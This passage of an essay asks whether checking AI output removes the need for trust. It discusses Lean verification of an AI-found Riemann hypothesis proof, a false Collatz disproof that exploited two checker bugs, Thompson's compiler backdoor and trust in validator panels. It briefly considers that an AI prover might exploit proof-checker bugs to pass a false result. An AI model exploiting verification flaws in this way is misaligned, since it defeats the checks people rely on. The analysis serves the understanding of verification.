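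Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, presumably because an error in them would probably have made the statement false.

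### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no readable paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which answers Buzzard's four questions in turn.

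The statement was the easy part this time, because Mathlib already had one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before the proof appeared. It concerns the zeta function $\zeta$, and says that for every complex number $s$,

$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0,\ s \neq 1 \text{ and } s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\}, \text{ then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

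The negative even numbers are already known to be zeros of the zeta function, which has no finite value at 1. A number theorist can compare the statement with a textbook in a minute, though Mathlib's definition of $\zeta$ has to be right too. Experts had vetted the statement before Alpöge released anything, which made it much harder for him or Claude to substitute an easier one.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his results check by check in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Together with the communities' statement, they show which kinds of failure each check excluded:

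| Check | Result | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every module | No errors; dozens of people obtained the same exported proof | Missing or broken parts, or a proof that works only on the author's computer |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | All 8,322 identical | A doctored definition of the zeta function |
| Compare the theorem with a separate file that holds only Mathlib's statement | Two independent tools found a match | A proof of some other statement under the same name |
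| List the axioms that the theorem depends on | Only Lean's three standard ones | Gaps and extra assumptions |
| Check an exported copy that contains no running code | Accepted | Malicious code that interferes with the checker |
| Run checkers written by different people in different languages | Accepted | A bug in one checker only |
| Run checkers that come with a proof of their own correctness | Accepted | Flaws in Lean's logic, if set theory is sound |

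The list of axioms matters because Lean lets authors skip a step by writing "sorry", or declare anything they like as an axiom, and both shortcuts show up in the list. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that gets Lean's blue check marks by exploiting a flaw, outside the kernel, in how Lean slices strings of text. This trick also shows up in the axiom list. The flaw affected Lean 4.33.1, the version in which Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof, so checking the list ruled out a real method of cheating.

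Some runs had problems. The checker lean4lean hit its default step limit on five modules and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two other checkers declined the proof, rather than rejecting it, because they didn't support one type of definition in it. A newer version of one of these accepted it. Sutherland lists these runs alongside the successes.

Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run his checks. So did Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, whose separate verification appears in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic's AI therefore helped both to find the proof and to run the tests. This would be a serious weakness if the AI's report were the only evidence, but Rubinstein published his scripts, Sutherland published his logs and digital fingerprints of the files, and dozens of other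 people compiled the code themselves.

Repeating the checks takes a powerful computer, though not an extraordinary one. Sutherland estimates that the full comparison needs about 100 gigabytes of memory. The fastest checker needs about 50, and finished in just over three minutes on a large machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its Fermat proof, his own computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company lent him a 96-core machine, so he depended on Anthropic's hardware to check its claim. Any university with a large server could check the Riemann proof without such help.

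### A disproof that should have failed

Four months earlier, Lean had accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, though nobody had actually disproved it. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Ramana Kumar published the Lean disproof, which he had produced with the help of AI, on 25 July 2026. Both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main outside checker, accepted it.

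De Moura explained in his *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) that two unrelated bugs were involved. Lean's kernel skipped a check on part of one complicated kind of definition. The old nanoda made that check but failed to verify a name elsewhere. Kumar's file contained a meaningless expression in the part that Lean's kernel didn't check, written in a form that nanoda's bug would let through.

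On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of "False", a statement that is untrue by definition. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so the same method could have proved both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report. A fix for the nanoda bug had already existed for a week.

The episode also showed the limits of a tool called comparator, which Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that might be dishonest. It compares the theorem with a trusted statement and runs the kernel where the author cannot interfere with it. The developers acknowledge in the release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) that an author could exploit the bug despite these precautions. Six days earlier, they had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the notes for version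 4.32.1 (2026), that bug did not affect comparator.

De Moura argues that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false disproof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. This is convincing for honest mistakes, which are very unlikely to trigger unrelated bugs in both programs at once. It is less convincing for an author who wants to cheat, because they can look for a bug in each checker and then write a proof that exploits all of them. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

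Two checkers can also share a bug if one copies the other's design. The bug in Lean's kernel affected lean4lean too, because lean4lean's author had ported that part from the official version. This is another case of correlated errors, though here the programmers could find the shared mistake by reading the code.

Nobody seems to have caught an AI exploiting a bug in Lean without being told to. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and reviewed the Collatz fix, knows only of publicity stunts (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). Others are more worried. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a wager on whether, within a year, a flawed AI proof of a significant result will pass comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of expert attention.

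### Smaller kernels, more checkers

Lean's homepage has advertised a "minimal trusted kernel" that ["guarantees absolute correctness"](Lean).

The Collatz file showed that this promise was too strong. According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire history. The developers then extended the kernel for Lean 4, partly to make it faster, and introduced some bugs in the process.

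Paulson responded to the false disproof with *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other assistants too, and that someone might discover a very serious new one tomorrow. But his question is fair. HOL Light, an older assistant, has a kernel of about 500 lines and builds its more complicated definitions outside it, where a mistake can't create a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles many of these definitions itself, including the kind behind the Collatz bug.

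Lean's developers have simplified some of the logic, but they have mainly responded with more checkers. They run a public testing site, the Lean Kernel Arena, which had five checkers in February 2026, by Breitner's count. By late November it listed 36, including one written in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX. Nine of the 36 accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs in the test suite.

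The number 36 overstates how many independent checkers are available. Two of the entries are versions of Lean's official kernel, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes nanobruijn as a modified copy of nanoda. The invalid proofs also mainly test for mistakes somebody has already thought of.

A better defence against unknown bugs is a checker with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem. On 30 July, two days after the Collatz fix, Breitner asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in set theory. The result could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use, because it had to produce a new justification on every run. His later checker, con-leche, which checked the Riemann proof in just over three minutes, comes with a single proof that covers every run. Something still has to check the proof about con-leche,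 but that proof is fixed, so people can take their time examining it, and no author of a new theorem can tamper with it.

### What people still have to trust

The *trusted base* of a checking system consists of the parts that must work correctly for its verdict to mean anything. After all these checks, the Riemann proof still depends on the following:

- The statement, and every definition beneath it, must mean what mathematicians think it means.
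- The axioms must not contradict one another. *Lean4Lean* cites an earlier proof that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory, with some added assumptions about very large infinite sets, is consistent. Mathematicians have worked with set theory for over a century without finding a contradiction, but they cannot prove its consistency without assuming something at least as strong.
- At least one of the checkers must have judged this proof correctly.
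- The computers and the software beneath the checker must have run it properly. A random fault on one machine would be very unlikely to recur on dozens of others.
- The people who reported these results must have run the checks competently and described them honestly.

The last item matters most to someone who can't read Lean, because she has to take the community's word, much as the patient takes a pharmacist's. Mathlib's reviewers could let her down in Baier's full sense by carelessly approving a wrong definition, whereas the kernel can only malfunction. She also depends on institutions. The organisation that develops Lean runs on philanthropic grants and plans to become a permanent nonprofit foundation after five years, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

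This dependence may grow as AI writes more of the definitions. Human experts review what goes into Mathlib, but Axiom's theorem about simple groups relies on a separate AI-generated library. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large effort to formalise the subject but are deeply concerned about calls to do it as fast as possible. They think doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. The kernel would accept thousands of later theorems built on a subtly wrong definition.

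### Proof as a social process

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that formal checking could not give people the confidence they get from ordinary proofs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, they write that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read the proof, explain it to others, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose errors. They argued that formal verifications of programs were so long and tedious that nobody would want to read or discuss them, so they would not go through the process that makes mathematics reliable.

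The Riemann proof is as unreadable as they feared. Yet a social process formed around it within a day, as people compiled the code, compared statements and ran other proof checkers in public. These checks are easier to repeat than a reading. When a referee reports that a long argument seems right, a sceptic has to read it all again, but anyone who doubts Sutherland's result can download the same 7.7-gigabyte file and run a different program on it.

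Reading also has limits that have become more obvious since 1979. In 2019 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, wrote down a proof so complicated that he wasn't certain it was correct. A year later he asked Buzzard whether Lean could check it, and Quanta Magazine's *Lean Computer Program Confirms Peter Scholze Proof* (2021) reports that Lean confirmed the proof. On the day Alpöge released his code, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that readers using AI reported problems with the draft within hours.

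Lipton returned to the subject in *The Future of Mathematics* (2020), a blog post about Lean. He observed that the old debate was about whether programming should become more like mathematics, and that people were now asking whether mathematics should become more like programming. The post also relays a colleague's suggestion that a bug in Lean would probably be easier to catch than a mistake in a human proof, because others could reproduce it. The Collatz episode supports this. Gopinathan didn't have to persuade anyone that the disproof was wrong, because he could give them a short file that proved "False" on their own computers.

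De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that no machine can completely take over translating an informal idea into a formal statement, because whether the translation is faithful is itself an informal question. This is Buzzard's first question, and for the Riemann hypothesis, number theorists answered it after reading the formal statement.

### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

The social process that the three described also helped mathematicians understand why a theorem holds, whereas Lean checks only that it does. Alpöge said he released only code because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres reports that Konstantin Kakaes, writing in *Quanta*, expected mathematicians to accept the result before anyone understood it, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought it would take years to distil the ideas.

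Alpöge's code proves the Riemann hypothesis and the analogous statement for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians care about many other L-functions, but the certificate gives no information about those. Someone who understood the argument might be able to tell which of them it extends to, or why it doesn't extend further.

People have begun to understand the proof. By 22 November Rubinstein had posted a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler statements but does not prove them, so readers who want the complete argument still need the Lean code. A much shorter version of the code, with 76,000 lines, came out on 25 November, and Rubinstein checked that too.

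People can reasonably use a theorem before they understand it, as they do with most of what experts tell them. If there were a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a cryptographer whose method is secure only if the hypothesis holds could rely on the proof without understanding it. Mathematicians who wanted to learn why the primes behave as they do would still have most of their work to do.

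### Why the patient's question is different

Machine checking works so well for proofs because a proof contains everything that bears on its theorem, so nobody needs to observe the world to find out whether a step is valid. But reasoning from Lean's three axioms cannot establish what an antibiotic and a heart drug will do in a patient's body, because that requires observation.

An author could write a formal argument about her drugs, but only by assuming some pharmacology. It might start from the assumptions that the antibiotic doesn't affect a certain liver enzyme and that only this enzyme breaks down the heart drug, and then derive that the dose in her blood will stay the same. Lean could verify the derivation perfectly. If the first assumption is false, the conclusion may still be wrong, and she may still end up in hospital. (The exercise would have some value, because it would force the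 author to list every assumption for a pharmacist to examine.)

Her question also has no agreed formal statement. Experts could write down the Riemann hypothesis exactly and check the wording long before anyone proved it. But "safe" is as ambiguous here as it was in the claims sent to the validators, and two careful pharmacists might disagree about what counts as safe.

Disagreement about the drug claim is also harder to resolve. A lone validator who votes against the panel may lose money, and the others can't easily tell whether she has found a real problem or made a mistake. Gopinathan contradicted two checkers that had accepted the Collatz file, but his evidence settled the matter within an hour because anyone could test it. Comparable evidence about the drug claim might take a clinical trial.

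People can also use formal proof outside pure mathematics, especially in software, where they can state exactly what a program should do. In slides from June 2026, Lean's developers describe how Ilya Sergey verified a safety component of the programming language Move in 27 working days with Claude's help. He would have expected the work to take five or six months otherwise. An engineer could also prove that the patient's drug checker never skips a medicine on her list and always shows a warning when its database contains one. That would remove some dangers, but the patient would still depend on the people who decided what went into the database.

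## Does checking remove the need for trust or only move it?

If a panel has certified the patient's reply, she can still ask why she should believe the panel. The network might answer that an auditor tests its validators every month, but then she can ask about the auditor. Laid out in steps, the argument that this never stops goes as follows:

1. The patient accepts the reply because a checker passed it.
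2. This gives her a good reason only if she has a good reason to think the checker reliable.
3. She cannot test the checker herself, for the same reasons that she could not test the model.
4. So she depends on whoever vouches for the checker.
5. She cannot test that person or organisation either, so the same problem arises again.
6. The chain therefore goes on forever unless she takes somebody's word without a further check.

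Philosophers call this kind of argument a regress. If it works, it proves that checking moves her dependence without removing it. Checking could still reduce her dependence, because she might rely on the last person in the chain for much less than she relied on the model for. Step 3 also fails for some checks. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, even if they couldn't have found the two factors themselves.

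### Why nobody can check everything

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that someone who insisted on thinking independently about everything, rather than trusting others, would only end up uninformed. He lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, including beliefs about why his car stalls (the carburettor needs rebuilding) and what causes his irregular heartbeat, and calls the list "virtually endless".

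Experts are in the same position. On a large physics experiment, each member may have the evidence for one part of the result and lack the training to assess the rest. Hardwig argued in 1991 that such a physicist can still know the result, although her knowledge is partly "blind" because other people hold the reasons for it. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) sets out three alternatives that Hardwig wanted to avoid: nobody knows anything in fields with too much evidence for one person, people can know things while ignoring most of the best evidence, or only the group knows. Hardwig concluded that scientists have "no alternative to trust".

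Scientists check one another through peer review and replication, but people have to do that checking too. Koskinen quotes the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who wrote that we depend on a "wide network of people who 'police' our epistemic communities". A reader who relies on peer review counts on reviewers she will never meet to have read the paper honestly and carefully.

Hardwig may have exaggerated how blind scientists' trust is. Rolin (2014), in *Susann Wagenknecht's "Facing the Incompleteness of Epistemic Trust"*, discusses a study of two research groups whose members questioned their colleagues, sometimes watched them work, and sought second opinions. Rolin accepts that scientists can gather evidence of competence this way, but she thinks they assume a colleague is honest until they have a reason to doubt it, partly because it is wrong to suspect someone without a reason.

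Testing a panel of validators on a few hundred solved drug cases can show that the panel is competent, but not that its operators will stay honest when a drug company offers them money. We also have much less moral reason to presume honesty in an anonymous operator who is paid per vote than in a colleague.

### Thompson's compiler

Programmers know the regress from *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), the Turing Award lecture by Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system. It concerns compilers, the programs that translate the source code people write into instructions a computer can run. The C compiler was itself written in C, so an existing copy had to translate each new version.

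Thompson exploited this in three steps:

1. He changed the compiler so that, whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a secret password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this.
2. He added a second change, so that whenever the compiler translated a compiler, it inserted both changes into the result.
3. He compiled this version, installed it, and deleted both changes from the source code.

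After that, a reviewer could read every line of the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong. The secret password survived because the installed compiler put it back each time. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more. He added that someone could hide the same trick at lower levels, down to the instructions built into the hardware, where it would be harder to detect.

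The lecture is good evidence for the regress, but later work on the same attack shows that the regress can become much less worrying. In a 2009 dissertation, David A. Wheeler described a test in which a second, unrelated compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting program then compiles that source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final result should match it byte for byte. The tester still has to trust the second compiler, but only not to contain the same trick. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, just as someone trying to pass off a false theorem in Lean may have to find bugs in several proof checkers.

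### Relying on people without trusting them

Edouard Machery thinks the chain can end without trust. In *Science Without Trust* (2025), he uses "trust" in a thinner sense than Baier's, with no mention of betrayal. He takes trusting a scientist to mean thinking and acting on the assumption that she has good reasons for what she reports. Relying on her means assuming only that she *can* have good reasons and is *trying* to.

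Machery uses the example of Ty Cobb, whose career batting average of .366 he gives as the best in baseball. Even Cobb failed more often than he succeeded, so his manager would usually have been wrong to assume that he would get a hit, but was still right to rely on him by putting him in the line-up. Similarly, a lost hiker may follow directions from a stranger who isn't sure of the way, and then ask the next person she meets.

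Machery argues that such reliance is justified if it rests on things that indicate competence and good intentions, as batting statistics do, unlike horoscopes. He discusses a senior scientist who stopped reviewing a junior colleague's original data after some exciting early results, and later discovered that the colleague had made the data up. Machery says she can keep doing science with collaborators without going back to trusting people, by looking for real evidence that they are able and honest.

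This describes well how to work with fallible people, but the patient needs more. This kind of reliance supports only the belief that the reply *might* be right. The hiker can turn round and the manager has other innings, but the patient may not be able to undo the effect of the tablets. She can follow the hiker's example and ask someone else before she takes them, but then the certificate hasn't settled her question.

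Machery's indicators also need a trustworthy source. Batting averages are trustworthy partly because thousands of people watch each game and anyone can count the hits. If only the network records its validators' accuracy, the patient is back at step 4. Since programs don't have intentions in the ordinary sense, she would also need evidence about their operators, who may be trying to match the majority. Machery limits his argument to scientists relying on one another and sets aside what the public should do.

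### Relying on processes that work

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, object to step 2 of the regress. They start from Alvin Goldman's *process reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can show that it does. Someone who gets a good espresso from a reliable machine can expect another good one tomorrow without knowing how the machine works. Likewise, the patient would be justified in believing a certificate if the panel were in fact reliable.

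Durán and Formanek apply this to computer simulations with too many steps for any person to follow, and call the result *computational reliabilism*. (They speak of trusting results, but they mean something closer to justified reliance.) They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- *Verification and validation*: testing whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match the world.
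- *Robustness analysis*: testing whether differently built models give the same result.
- The record of similar methods that worked or failed.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Formanek also think Goldman's theory sets too low a standard, because it cannot explain why scientists test their methods. So they add a requirement that a researcher who calls a test reliable must be able to give reasons. The sources of reliability must themselves be reliable, forming what they call a "retrospective reliability chain". For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated is worthless if it starts from a faulty random-number generator. In a footnote, they ask where this chain ends and admit that they cannot answer.

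Under computational reliabilism, therefore, the regress remains, but the patient doesn't have to follow it. She can be justified in using a sound checker without investigating it, as long as specialists examine the links and can defend them when someone objects. This seems right, though it doesn't help her tell a sound checker from a bad one. Two patients might hold identical certificates, one from a reliable panel and one from a careless panel. Only the first patient would be justified in relying on hers, and neither could tell which panel had issued her certificate.

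*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and warns against using accuracy as the only indicator. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a program to sort ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. On about 1,850 photographs it scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the original score didn't come simply from memorising photographs.

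Durán argues that nobody is justified in calling a person a criminal on this basis, however well the program scores. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the program had no access to either. So he also asks for evidence that the program fits established science and that communities of researchers and users have debated and tested it. He doesn't say how to weigh these kinds of evidence when they conflict.

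A system's reliability can also vary from place to place. Durán reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' judgements in South Korea and Denmark. A drug checker certified as reliable in one country's hospitals may likewise be less reliable in another's.

### When nobody fully understands the checker

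Koskinen argues that opaque AI doesn't fit theories based on trust, and that theories based on reliability don't account for it satisfactorily. Philosophers who follow Hardwig usually assume that a biologist can use a microscope she doesn't understand because somebody else understands it and answers for it. On this view, people who cross a bridge trust its engineers. But many AI systems are too complex for even their developers to follow, so no developer can answer for them with full knowledge, and the systems can't answer for themselves. Koskinen thinks Durán and Formanek accurately describe how scientists use such systems but don't address who is responsible.

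She illustrates the problem with an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small, brightly coloured patch that anyone can print and put in a scene. Image classifiers then label the picture a toaster, almost regardless of what else is in it. Researchers found this weakness by attacking the classifiers, and nobody could fully explain why the attack worked.

In reply, Peters (2024) argues in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that responsibility doesn't require full understanding. Parents are responsible for the damage a three-year-old does, although they don't fully understand the child's mind. Scientists don't fully understand their own minds either, so Koskinen's standard would rule out trusting any scientist. Peters thinks developers can be responsible for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it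 meets accepted standards. He also worries that a stricter test would give AI companies an excuse to deny responsibility for their products.

Koskinen answered that a scientist who classifies data can explain her criteria on request, but the explanations that other programs produce for an AI's output don't let researchers check whether each decision was acceptable. She added that developers can be morally and sometimes legally responsible for building a tool even if they can't take informed responsibility for its individual results. Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, replied with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease. The neuroradiologist can point to plaques on the scan, her training and her record of correct diagnoses, but she can't fully explain how her brain reached the diagnosis. Peters thinks explanation tools can supply similar reasons, and that trust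 and responsibility come in degrees.

Peters is right that full understanding is too much to demand, but his example of the parents doesn't fully support his argument. A court can make them pay for a window their son breaks, but their liability is no reason to believe what he says about antibiotics.

The dispute also affects which checker to choose. A panel of language models is as opaque as the model it checks, so using one adds to the opacity that worries Koskinen. If a short, readable program decides whether to accept an answer instead, someone can understand that program and take responsibility for it, as she asks. This is why an AI that nobody understands can write a proof for Lean to check without raising the same problem.

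### Making the surroundings trustworthy

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind or Google Research, call for both better models and better institutions around them. They want AI systems to be competent and to behave as an honest inquirer would, for example by admitting the limits of their knowledge. They also want *falsifiability*, meaning that a system must leave a record of its reasoning and state what would prove its conclusion wrong. They use "trust" in a thin sense.

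They argue that good models are not enough, because even a human expert's credibility depends partly on peer review and on penalties for dishonesty. AI systems would therefore carry cryptographic credentials that identify their owner and version, and would log their exchanges in a form nobody can alter. If two systems disagreed about the patient's drugs, a third could examine both logs and decide between them. It would log its decision for others to audit.

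That last step doesn't end the regress, but it lets people inspect each link. How much this helps depends on whether anyone inspects them, and the patient probably won't. Marchal and colleagues also acknowledge that current models often give plausible explanations that don't reflect how they reached their answers, so a perfect log might preserve a misleading account. They warn that records of who produced what could aid surveillance, and a log of questions about heart drugs would be an obvious target.

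*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* raises a different difficulty for any central checker. People need to know that its process is reliable to know that its verdicts are right, and vice versa. The paper's remedy is to have many human intermediaries contest one another's claims, with AI as one participant among them.

The circularity is real, but people can avoid it when they can find the answer another way. For example, researchers can give volunteers both drugs and measure how much of each stays in the blood, without consulting any checker. Contestation helps mainly because it gives people a reason to look for such evidence. If the intermediaries all take their answers from the same database, they won't discover its mistakes by arguing with each other.

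### How can a user choose between checkers?

Suppose the panel certifies that the drugs are safe together, but a rival service run by pharmacists flags the combination. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He identified five kinds of evidence, and each has a counterpart for checkers:

| Goldman's evidence | What the patient could look for | How it could mislead her |
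|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Whether the pharmacists cite a case report, and whether the panel has an answer to it | A fluent argument can be wrong |
| Agreement from other experts | What other checkers conclude | They may use the same model or database |
| Appraisals of the experts | Licences, accreditation and test results | She now has to judge the appraisers |
| Interests and biases | Who pays each checker, and whether they want a particular verdict | Owners can hide their interests |
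| Track records | How often past verdicts turned out right | A checker may publish only its successes |

Goldman argued that if a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, a thousand followers agreeing with him gives a novice no more evidence than the guru's word alone, because they would have agreed whether or not he was right.

He put more weight on track records, because novices can sometimes judge an expert's results without understanding the methods. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. The patient can't confirm in the same way that the two tablets are safe together, because she could take both and feel fine even if the combination harms one patient in a hundred.

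Other indicators are themselves uncertain. Miller and Freiman discuss the philosopher Gloria Origgi's point that people are often unsure how well a mark of prestige indicates reliability and how much other people value it. A certificate could become valuable simply because hospitals expect other hospitals to accept it. So Goldman's tests improve the patient's chances of picking the better checker, especially if she can find out who pays each one, but they don't give her the evidence about the drugs.

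### Five validators and the person who appoints them

Simple arithmetic shows that checking can do more than move trust. Suppose a drug company wants a certificate for a dangerous combination, and each validator has a 10 percent chance of being *captured*, meaning that the company controls its vote. With one validator, the company has a 10 percent chance of getting its certificate.

Now suppose the network uses five validators, and the company needs three of them. If the captures are independent, the chance that it controls at least three is

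$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086,$$

or about 0.9 percent. But somebody has to appoint the five. If there is a 2 percent chance that the company controls the appointer, who can then fill the panel with the company's friends, the total becomes

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.0086 \approx 0.028.$$

The risk rises from 0.9 percent to about 2.8 percent. The patient now depends on someone she may never have heard of, who accounts for about 70 percent of the remaining risk. But 2.8 percent is still much lower than 10 percent, so her dependence has shrunk as well as moved.

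The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because somebody must appoint a lone validator too. With the same appointer, the lone validator's risk would be 11.8 percent. But adding validators soon stops helping, because it can't protect against a captured appointer. A panel of nine, of which the company needs five, still has a risk of 2.1 percent.

More supervision can increase the risk of a corrupted verdict. Suppose that five separate offices stand above the panel of five, and that each has a 2 percent chance of being captured and could corrupt the verdict by itself. The total risk is 10.4 percent, slightly higher than for one validator with nobody above it. An office that can only block certificates does not add to this risk, because capturing it wouldn't produce a false certificate, though it could delay good ones. Before adding a layer of oversight, a designer should therefore ask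 whether it could create a bad verdict or only stop one.

### When moving dependence also reduces it

Checkers also make honest mistakes, and a certificate changes what the patient does. Let $m$ be the share of wrong replies that the checker passes. Let $c$ be the share of wrong replies that she would catch without a certificate, perhaps by phoning a pharmacist, and $c'$ the share of wrongly certified replies that she would still catch. The checker leaves fewer wrong replies uncaught only if

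$$m(1-c') < 1-c.$$

Suppose she would normally phone the pharmacist about half the time, and the pharmacist would always catch the mistake. Then 50 of every 100 wrong replies would mislead her. If the certificate reassures her so much that she never phones, the checker has to catch half of the wrong replies to keep that number at 50. A checker that caught two fifths, roughly the share that a second model's disagreement exposed in the experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, would leave 60 to mislead her. She would be worse off with the checker, even though it never made a correct reply wrong.

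$m$ is easier to make small when checking an answer is easier than finding one, and the factors of 8,051 are an extreme case. An easy check also lets more people object, so the patient depends less on any one of them. If only six specialists in the country can assess a claim, she needs those six to be careful and honest, but if any pharmacy student can assess it, thousands of people could spot a mistake.

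Drug warnings are often easier to check than reassurances. If a chatbot warns that two drugs interact and cites a case report, a pharmacist can read the report. If it says they don't interact, she has to consider everywhere that evidence of an interaction might be. Yet a false reassurance is more likely to hurt the patient than a false warning. An easy check must also examine the right thing. Thompson showed that source code can be easy to read and still differ from what the computer runs.

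The checker's failures also need to be independent of the model's and of other checkers'. In the example of the five validators, suppose half of each one's 10 percent risk of capture comes from a shared sponsor that would give the company control of all five at once. Each validator still has a 10 percent risk of capture, but the risk of a corrupt verdict, leaving the appointer aside, rises from 0.9 percent to 5.1 percent.

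Even a rare failure can do a lot of damage if nobody notices it. Thompson's trick left no trace in the source code, but according to *Trusting Trust*, a page of programming notes, a small bug made the altered compiler grow by one byte every time it compiled itself, and someone in another department noticed. Durán describes a much worse case, the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its error messages were cryptic, and its operators had not learned how to respond to them.

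Kappel's account of trust offers one answer to where the regress ends. He treats trust as a disposition to believe a source without first working through an argument for its reliability. In his view, this can produce knowledge if the person discriminates between sources and would stop believing one when signs of trouble appeared. So the regress can end with someone who has no further proof but is ready to change her mind. This also depends on visibility, because her readiness only helps if the signs reach her.

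A drug checker's less dangerous mistakes may be easier to notice. If a panel wrongly rejects a safe combination, the patient phones her pharmacist, learns that the drugs are fine and complains. If it wrongly accepts a dangerous one, her doctors may blame the harm on her existing heart disease, and nobody tells the network. An operator who learns only from complaints would keep loosening the rule.

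Finally, people who notice a failure must be able to act on it. A patient who can switch to another checker limits her own losses and gives the operator a reason to improve. An appeal can help even when she can't switch. Suppose she would appeal half of all corrupt verdicts, and the appeal body has its own 10 percent chance of being captured but otherwise always decides correctly. The 2.8 percent risk from the panel and its appointer then falls to about 1.6 percent. But if the same person appoints both bodies, a captured appointer can also corrupt the appeal, and the risk falls only to about 2.5 percent.

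## Can auditors and regulators carry the trust that a model cannot?

If a chatbot gives wrong medical advice and a patient ends up in hospital, nobody can fine the model or take away its licence. Its maker can retrain it, but the model has nothing to lose. Regulators and audit firms have something to lose, and they also have legal and professional obligations. The law gives a medicines regulator duties such as examining evidence before a product goes on sale. An auditor who signs a false report can lose her certification. Both keep records that a court can demand years later, and when they fail, a named person has to answer for it.

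This gives people a reason to be careful and gives the patient somewhere to complain, but it doesn't make any particular reply more accurate. The chatbot's maker is an institution too, and she might be able to sue it. But the maker profits when she believes the reply, and it holds most of the evidence about how often the chatbot is wrong. A regulator that earns nothing from sales and can demand that evidence is better placed to protect her, if it uses its powers.

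### Can anyone trust an organisation?

Most thick accounts of trust allow that an organisation can betray people. Hawley, in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, is more sceptical. She concludes that we would lose very little if we treated organisations as merely reliable or unreliable.

Hawley's main example is testimony. A person who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, which is why a lie wrongs you. Suppose a regulator's spokesman announces that the drug checker is safe. He is responsible for delivering the statement properly, but he doesn't personally vouch for the pharmacology. Each scientist behind the statement answers for one part of the work, and perhaps none of them knows that the whole statement is true. Hawley compares such a statement to a reading from a complex machine. We can hold the people who design, operate and maintain the machine responsible for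 its accuracy without thinking that any of them asserted the reading.

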